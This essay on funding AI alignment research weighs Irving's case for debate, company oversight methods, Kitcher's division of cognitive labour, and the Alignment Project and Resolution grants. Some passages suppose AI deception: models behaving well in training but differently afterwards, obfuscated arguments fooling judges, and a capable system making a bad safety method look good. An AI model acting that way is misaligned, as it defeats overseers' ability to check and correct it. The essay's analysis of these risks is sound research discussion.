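Irving supports both slowing AI progress and continuing safety research. When 80,000 Hours asked him when to slow down, he answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He guessed that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries, could slow progress if they all agreed. But he doubted that anyone could stop it entirely. He expected superintelligence to arrive before very long even with a slowdown, which is a reason to keep working on ways to make it safe.

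A slowdown in AI development could also make debate more useful. Irving mentioned that during a temporary pause, developers might be able to use safety methods that are two to ten times slower than the alternatives. In 2018 Christiano had thought that being ten times slower would almost certainly be fatal for a method. Debate requires extra computation for a second debater and a judge, and some protocols require many debates to check a single answer. The extra computation matters less if competitors have agreed to slow down too.

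MIRI's proposal also leaves room for research. In its 2024 update, MIRI said it wanted a halt to last until people understood AI far better and could keep the systems out of the wrong hands. Gaining that understanding would require research, which could include work on debate.

According to a note in the update, Soares and Yudkowsky believe humans should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would prefer that people first enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. On this view, current debate research would have little purpose even during a successful halt. But one reader replied that mind uploading was probably many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI might be only a few years away. If so, a halt would have to last for decades, and few governments have begun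 to discuss one.

A strict halt could also slow debate research. If nobody trained models that could sustain a long debate, researchers would have to study long debates through theory or with human debaters, as OpenAI's team did in 2019.

MIRI noted on its updates page that by the autumn of 2026, the heads of some AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. A slowdown now seemed less remote than it had in 2021, when Yudkowsky dismissed public pressure. But companies were still training new models and needed some way to judge the results.

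### What the companies rely on instead

Irving told 80,000 Hours that, at a rough guess, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to combine three methods against misaligned superintelligence: scalable oversight, character training and monitoring. Character training is meant to give a model generally good values and habits. Monitoring means checking what models do, and sometimes what happens inside them, to catch bad behaviour.

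The three approaches are meant to support one another. A model with a good character should be a more honest judge of the next model's work, and monitoring should catch some of the mistakes that get through. Irving pointed out that if developers had a perfectly good superintelligence, they could use it to supervise each stage of its own training. Instead they have to start with a weaker model and hope it guides its successors in the right direction. He thought the combination could work, but he knew of no strong argument that it would.

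The companies also differ in their character training. As Irving described it, Anthropic explains general values to its models and adds a few firm rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. He knew less about Google DeepMind's approach. If a method depends on the model judging well, these differences could affect the training signal as well as how the model behaves.

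Irving believes that since o1, the reasoning model OpenAI introduced in 2024, companies have trained models partly by asking a model to judge the results of tasks. This lets them train on tasks that have no answer key, though he expects the method to break down eventually. It doesn't require a debate, in which a second model is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. It is more like the judge-only condition that did worse than debate in Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment.

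Irving's account is an informed guess. He left Google DeepMind in 2024, and he told the interviewer he did not know for certain how the companies had trained their reasoning models. He also runs a non-profit that hopes to offer them theory he says they neglect, so he has some interest in finding gaps in their plans. The companies' published research on debate only partly fits his account. Google DeepMind's 2026 paper and Bowman's earlier work at Anthropic show that people at both companies took debate seriously enough to test it. But an experiment on competition mathematics does not show that a company trains, or plans to train, its commercial models with debate.

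The looser methods share debate's main problem. Irving said that obfuscated arguments could affect any form of scalable oversight once people can no longer check the work reliably, including constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Even without a debate, a model that judges its own work may find plenty of evidence for a false conclusion and miss the evidence against it.

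Christiano's argument is more convincing here than it was against agent foundations. In 2018 he was comparing his approach with a very different kind of research and had to guess how much it would help. Debate and the companies' looser methods, by contrast, both depend on a person or model judging work that is hard to check. A company that drops debate for self-critique still needs to know when a model will miss the flaw in a long argument, and debate researchers have studied that question more directly than almost anyone else.

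This gives companies a reason to want the research, but not necessarily to adopt the method. If self-critique is cheaper and has the same weakness, a company will pay for a second debater only if the debater catches enough more mistakes. Google DeepMind's experiment is the best evidence so far that a second debater can do this, though only on mathematics problems that the judge could often solve without help.

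## The argument for funding many uncertain bets

Someone who thinks debate has only a 5% chance of working can still want to fund it. The portfolio argument is that several approaches that will each probably fail are worth funding together, because one of them may succeed. The argument is weaker if the approaches would fail for the same reasons.

Suppose funders back five approaches, each with a 5% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Now suppose all five depend on good behaviour learned in training carrying over to much more capable systems, and that there is a 30% chance of this. Each approach then has a 5% chance overall only if it has a one in six chance when the condition holds. If the approaches are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success is 0.3 × (1 − (5/6)⁵), or about 18%. If they always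 succeed or fail together, it is only 5%, and funding more than one adds nothing to the chance of success.

A shared condition also limits the overall chance of success. Ten independent approaches would have a 40% chance of at least one success, but ten that depend on the same condition would have a 25% chance, and adding more could never raise it above 30%. A critic who thought the condition had only a 6% chance of holding would put the chance that at least one of the five approaches succeeds at about 6%.

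The same arithmetic gives a rough value for debate. Adding it to four other approaches raises the chance of a success by about four percentage points if they are all independent, by between two and three points with the shared condition, and by nothing if they all succeed or fail together. Debate can add those points without being the best approach, but funders have to compare that gain with what the same people and money would add elsewhere. The 5% is only an assumption, since nobody knows the real chance for any of these approaches.

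### Kitcher's chemists

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), by the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, gives an influential account of why a research community should divide its effort. Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building toy models. Everyone agreed that X-rays gave an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist used them. Only model-building could have solved the problem, so the chemists never found the structure.

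Each chemist chose sensibly, but together they divided their effort badly, because another person adds less to a crowded method than to a neglected one. In Kitcher's simplest formula, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly adding people raises its chance toward p.

For example, let p be 40% for X-rays and 10% for models, and let k be 0.05, so that each extra chemist closes about 5% of the remaining gap. If 100 chemists all use X-rays, they have about a 40% chance of success. The best division is 64 on X-rays and 36 on models, which raises the chance to 47%. This assumes, as Kitcher did to simplify the algebra, that the two methods cannot both work. Until there are nearly 30 chemists, all of them should use X-rays.

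A small field can do worse by spreading its bets if methods achieve little until enough people work on them, a case Kitcher also considered. In his model of this case, a method with a fifth of the staff it needs has only about a tenth of its full chance of success. If a field with enough people to give one approach a 5% chance divides them equally among five such approaches, each has about a 0.5% chance, and the total is about 2.6%.

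Kitcher used continental drift as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit's choice was irrational on the evidence he had. He took a similar view of Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after almost every other chemist had abandoned it. Phlogiston does not exist, so Kitcher's defence of a stubborn minority doesn't require the minority to be right.

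Laudan had distinguished believing a theory from working on it, but Kitcher did not think this distinction alone justified working on a theory one doubts. Someone who wants the truth and works alone should normally pursue the theory most likely to be true. Pursuing a less likely theory becomes reasonable only because other people are already working on the most likely one.

He also argued that a community can divide its effort well without anyone intending it. A chemist who wants a prize may prefer a method with fewer rivals, and personal loyalty or perseverance can keep people working on an unpopular one. Sometimes one person switching to a new method adds too little to make it worthwhile, but the head of a laboratory who brings the staff along can add enough. Irving did something similar at AISI, and his attachment to debate may have helped the field by keeping the idea under study.

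Kitcher assumed that his self-interested chemists know each method's chances of success and how many people are using it, and he admitted that this was an idealisation. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of his research, the philosopher Michael Weisberg writes that he and Ryan Muldoon found models like Kitcher's to be fragile, because slightly weakening two key assumptions changed how they behaved. The models therefore do not show that competition for credit produces the best division. Marco Viola argued in *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) that institutions can play a large part too, though it is difficult in practice to move scientists from one method to another. These criticisms are about how a community achieves a good division of effort. Kitcher's reason for wanting one still stands, and funders have more responsibility for bringing it about.

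### Funders who make this argument

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, AISI's international research fund. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that new breakthroughs might change which safety methods are useful. It wanted people outside AI companies to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods did not scale as expected. The grant gave OpenAI no influence over which projects the fund chose.

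The bets should be uncorrelated, since the calculation in favor of funding many of them depends on it. In the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed independent teams that test different assumptions.

Resolution makes the argument more sharply. Its founders describe their plan as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". They believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless welcomed the new organisation in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He thought it would improve the chance of having better methods before AI systems began to build their successors.

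Resolution's founders also expect progress on one bet to help with others, which the simple calculation leaves out. For example, researchers might learn from learning theory when best to intervene in training but not what to aim for, and scalable oversight could supply the aim. Two partial successes might together produce a method that works. The founders want the researchers in one organisation because groups that exchange ideas only every six months would get few chances to combine them before superintelligence arrives.

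They also hope to learn from failure. Resolution plans to look for obstacles that show alignment is hard, and one reason it gives for staying outside the companies is that "we might need to yell". In the example with a shared condition, the failure of all five approaches would lower the probability that the condition holds from 30% to about 15%. Governments deciding whether to halt AI development would want to know that.

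### How much money there is, and how much goes to debate

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 new backers had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the total. Resolution's founders, some of whom had worked on the team that ran the fund, put the total at £30 million, perhaps because of rounding or later contributions. The fund chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Split among those projects, £27 million gives an average grant of about £450,000.

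Even the original £15 million was a lot for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution up to $160 million in 2026, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The two organisations went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Resolution will pass on a small part of the base grant to others, including outside researchers, but giving so much money to one organisation fits poorly with the argument for diversifying.

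The announcements do not say how much of this money will fund work on debate. Scientist AI, from the non-profit LawZero, is the closest to debate of the three projects UK AISI chose to illustrate its fund. In it, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Of the other two projects, one uses economic theory to design rules for AI systems and the other uses physics to make training more predictable.

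Debate is more prominent in the fund's research agenda. In one part, *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks for guarantees and impossibility results for scalable oversight protocols, and many of the alignment questions elsewhere in the agenda concern scalable oversight or debate. But UK AISI warned applicants not to take this as a sign of importance. It could describe those subjects in more detail because its own staff had worked on them. The fund's seven advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, who helped create the theory of how a weak computer can check a stronger one, and Buck Shlegeris, one of the amplification researchers.

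If six of the 60 projects were about debate and received average grants, they would get £2.7 million in total. Resolution lists debate as one of three methods within one of five areas, so debate would get about $11 million if the full $160 million were divided equally. Both figures could be far off, especially since Resolution's areas will depend on which research directors it hires. Still, debate probably receives a small part of the roughly $200 million in these two programmes, and the portfolio argument has to justify only that part.

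### Would the bets fail together?

If the sharp left turn that Soares predicted would defeat almost every current approach, then the approaches' chances of success are not independent. That is a reason to doubt the 23% figure, but not a reason to oppose funding many bets. Soares himself wanted a hundred bets aimed at the hardest problem.

Funding researchers from different fields can still produce approaches that fail for the same reasons. An economist's incentive scheme and a complexity theorist's debate protocol could both fail because a model behaved well during training but differently afterwards. Both would also be useless if no company adopted them. Resolution's founders say that none of the existing theory non-profits has yet affected how companies build their most advanced models.

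Resolution's bets also share a dependence on automation, because it expects most of its impact to come from using AI systems to automate research. Its founders are not confident that this will work in time, and they may need access to models that companies are reluctant to share. If automation has an even chance of working and every bet depends on it, Resolution's chance of success cannot be more than 50%, however many bets it makes. Putting the teams together partly makes up for this, because one team may notice a problem that also affects the others.

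Debate is a weaker candidate for an uncorrelated bet than some related research areas. It shares its main weakness with the companies' own oversight methods, so if those failed because nobody could check long arguments, debate would probably fail too. Research in agent foundations or learning theory may be less exposed to that problem. Debate would be more useful as insurance if the companies' methods failed because a judge with no opposing critic was too easy to fool.

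Recognising success is also difficult. Kitcher's chemists can always tell whether an answer is correct. When he extended his account to rival theories, he assumed that nature is "not hostile", so that a theory that overcomes all its problems is true. He acknowledged in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible. In AI safety this is a serious possibility, because a capable system might have reasons to make a bad method look good.

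If each of the five approaches has a 5% chance of working, and each one that doesn't work has a 20% chance of appearing to, the five would produce on average 0.25 real successes and about 0.95 false ones. Only about one in five apparent successes would be real, and funding more approaches of the same kind would not improve that ratio. Resolution hopes that theory will provide a second way, besides experiments, to screen out false progress. The history of debate research gives some support to this hope, since theorists made progress on obfuscated arguments while most experiments could not detect them.

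### Competition for researchers

Kitcher's small community did better by concentrating its people, and experienced alignment researchers are still scarce. Resolution's founders say a shortage of experienced people who could join founding teams is one obstacle to spending the available money. They admit they may make this shortage worse by recruiting the same people. Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities usually offer, though it will not match the shares that companies give their staff.

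Moving researchers between organisations does not create a new bet. AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus were pursuing different approaches before some of their members joined Resolution. If the teams they left shrink or close, the field could end up with more money but fewer independent groups. Resolution does not plan to hire early-career people who need a lot of mentoring, and its founders worry that this could reduce opportunities for them. The founders intend to recommend smaller organisations to funders, and may eventually give out more grants themselves.

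The Alignment Project is less open to this objection because it tried to bring in people from outside the field. Its grant holders include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, neither of whom came from another safety team. Applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Many of the applicants were probably new to the subject, so these figures do not show that experienced researchers are plentiful, but they suggest that the field can attract new researchers as well as divide existing ones among more projects.

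### When should a funder stop?

The portfolio calculation never gives a reason to drop an approach, because even one with a 0.1% chance of success adds something to the total. People can therefore use the argument to defend any project if they ignore what it costs.

Kitcher's formula avoids this because each person can work on only one method. With 100 chemists, if the full potential of model-building falls from 10% to 1%, the best number of model-builders falls from 36 to 13. It reaches zero only when X-rays are about 150 times as promising as model-building, or about 4.5 times with 30 chemists. In a large field, then, bad news about an approach is usually a reason to put fewer people on it, not to close it. The October 2026 result on debate protocols that treat human judgement as a black box could be news of this kind. But no one can measure the inputs to Kitcher's formula, so a funder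 would have to rely on judgement.

The Alignment Project has rules for ending a grant. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes monthly payments in arrears that depend on progress reports, then a check that the team delivered what it agreed. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), if a team cannot finish, a formal review follows, and the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back unless the team has good reasons.

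These rules test whether researchers did the work they promised, so a team that agreed to study a debate protocol and proved it hopeless would rightly pass. The rules do not cover whether anyone should then fund another debate protocol.

The end of a grant does more to force that decision, because researchers then have to persuade someone to pay again. The fund recommended that projects last between six months and two years. In February 2026 UK AISI planned to open another round that summer, but it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. Some debate projects may therefore stop for lack of a funder, whatever their results.

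Coefficient Giving tied the extra $52 million to growth, so Resolution can qualify by hiring well and needing more computing power, even if none of its approaches has produced a result. Resolution's founders have said they will seek much larger sums once they can show that partly automated research works. They have also said that their list of research areas may change, but not what result would lead them to drop debate from it.

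A strict deadline can end funding for an idea that later proves right. A funder who had given geologists until 1940 to explain what moved the continents would have cut off du Toit, and most geologists did not accept continental drift until the 1960s. A funder could instead decide in advance which results would reduce debate's share of the money. For example, if well-trained honest debaters kept losing on questions built to allow obfuscated arguments, the funder could halve the money for new protocols and restore it only if someone found a method that let honest debaters win.
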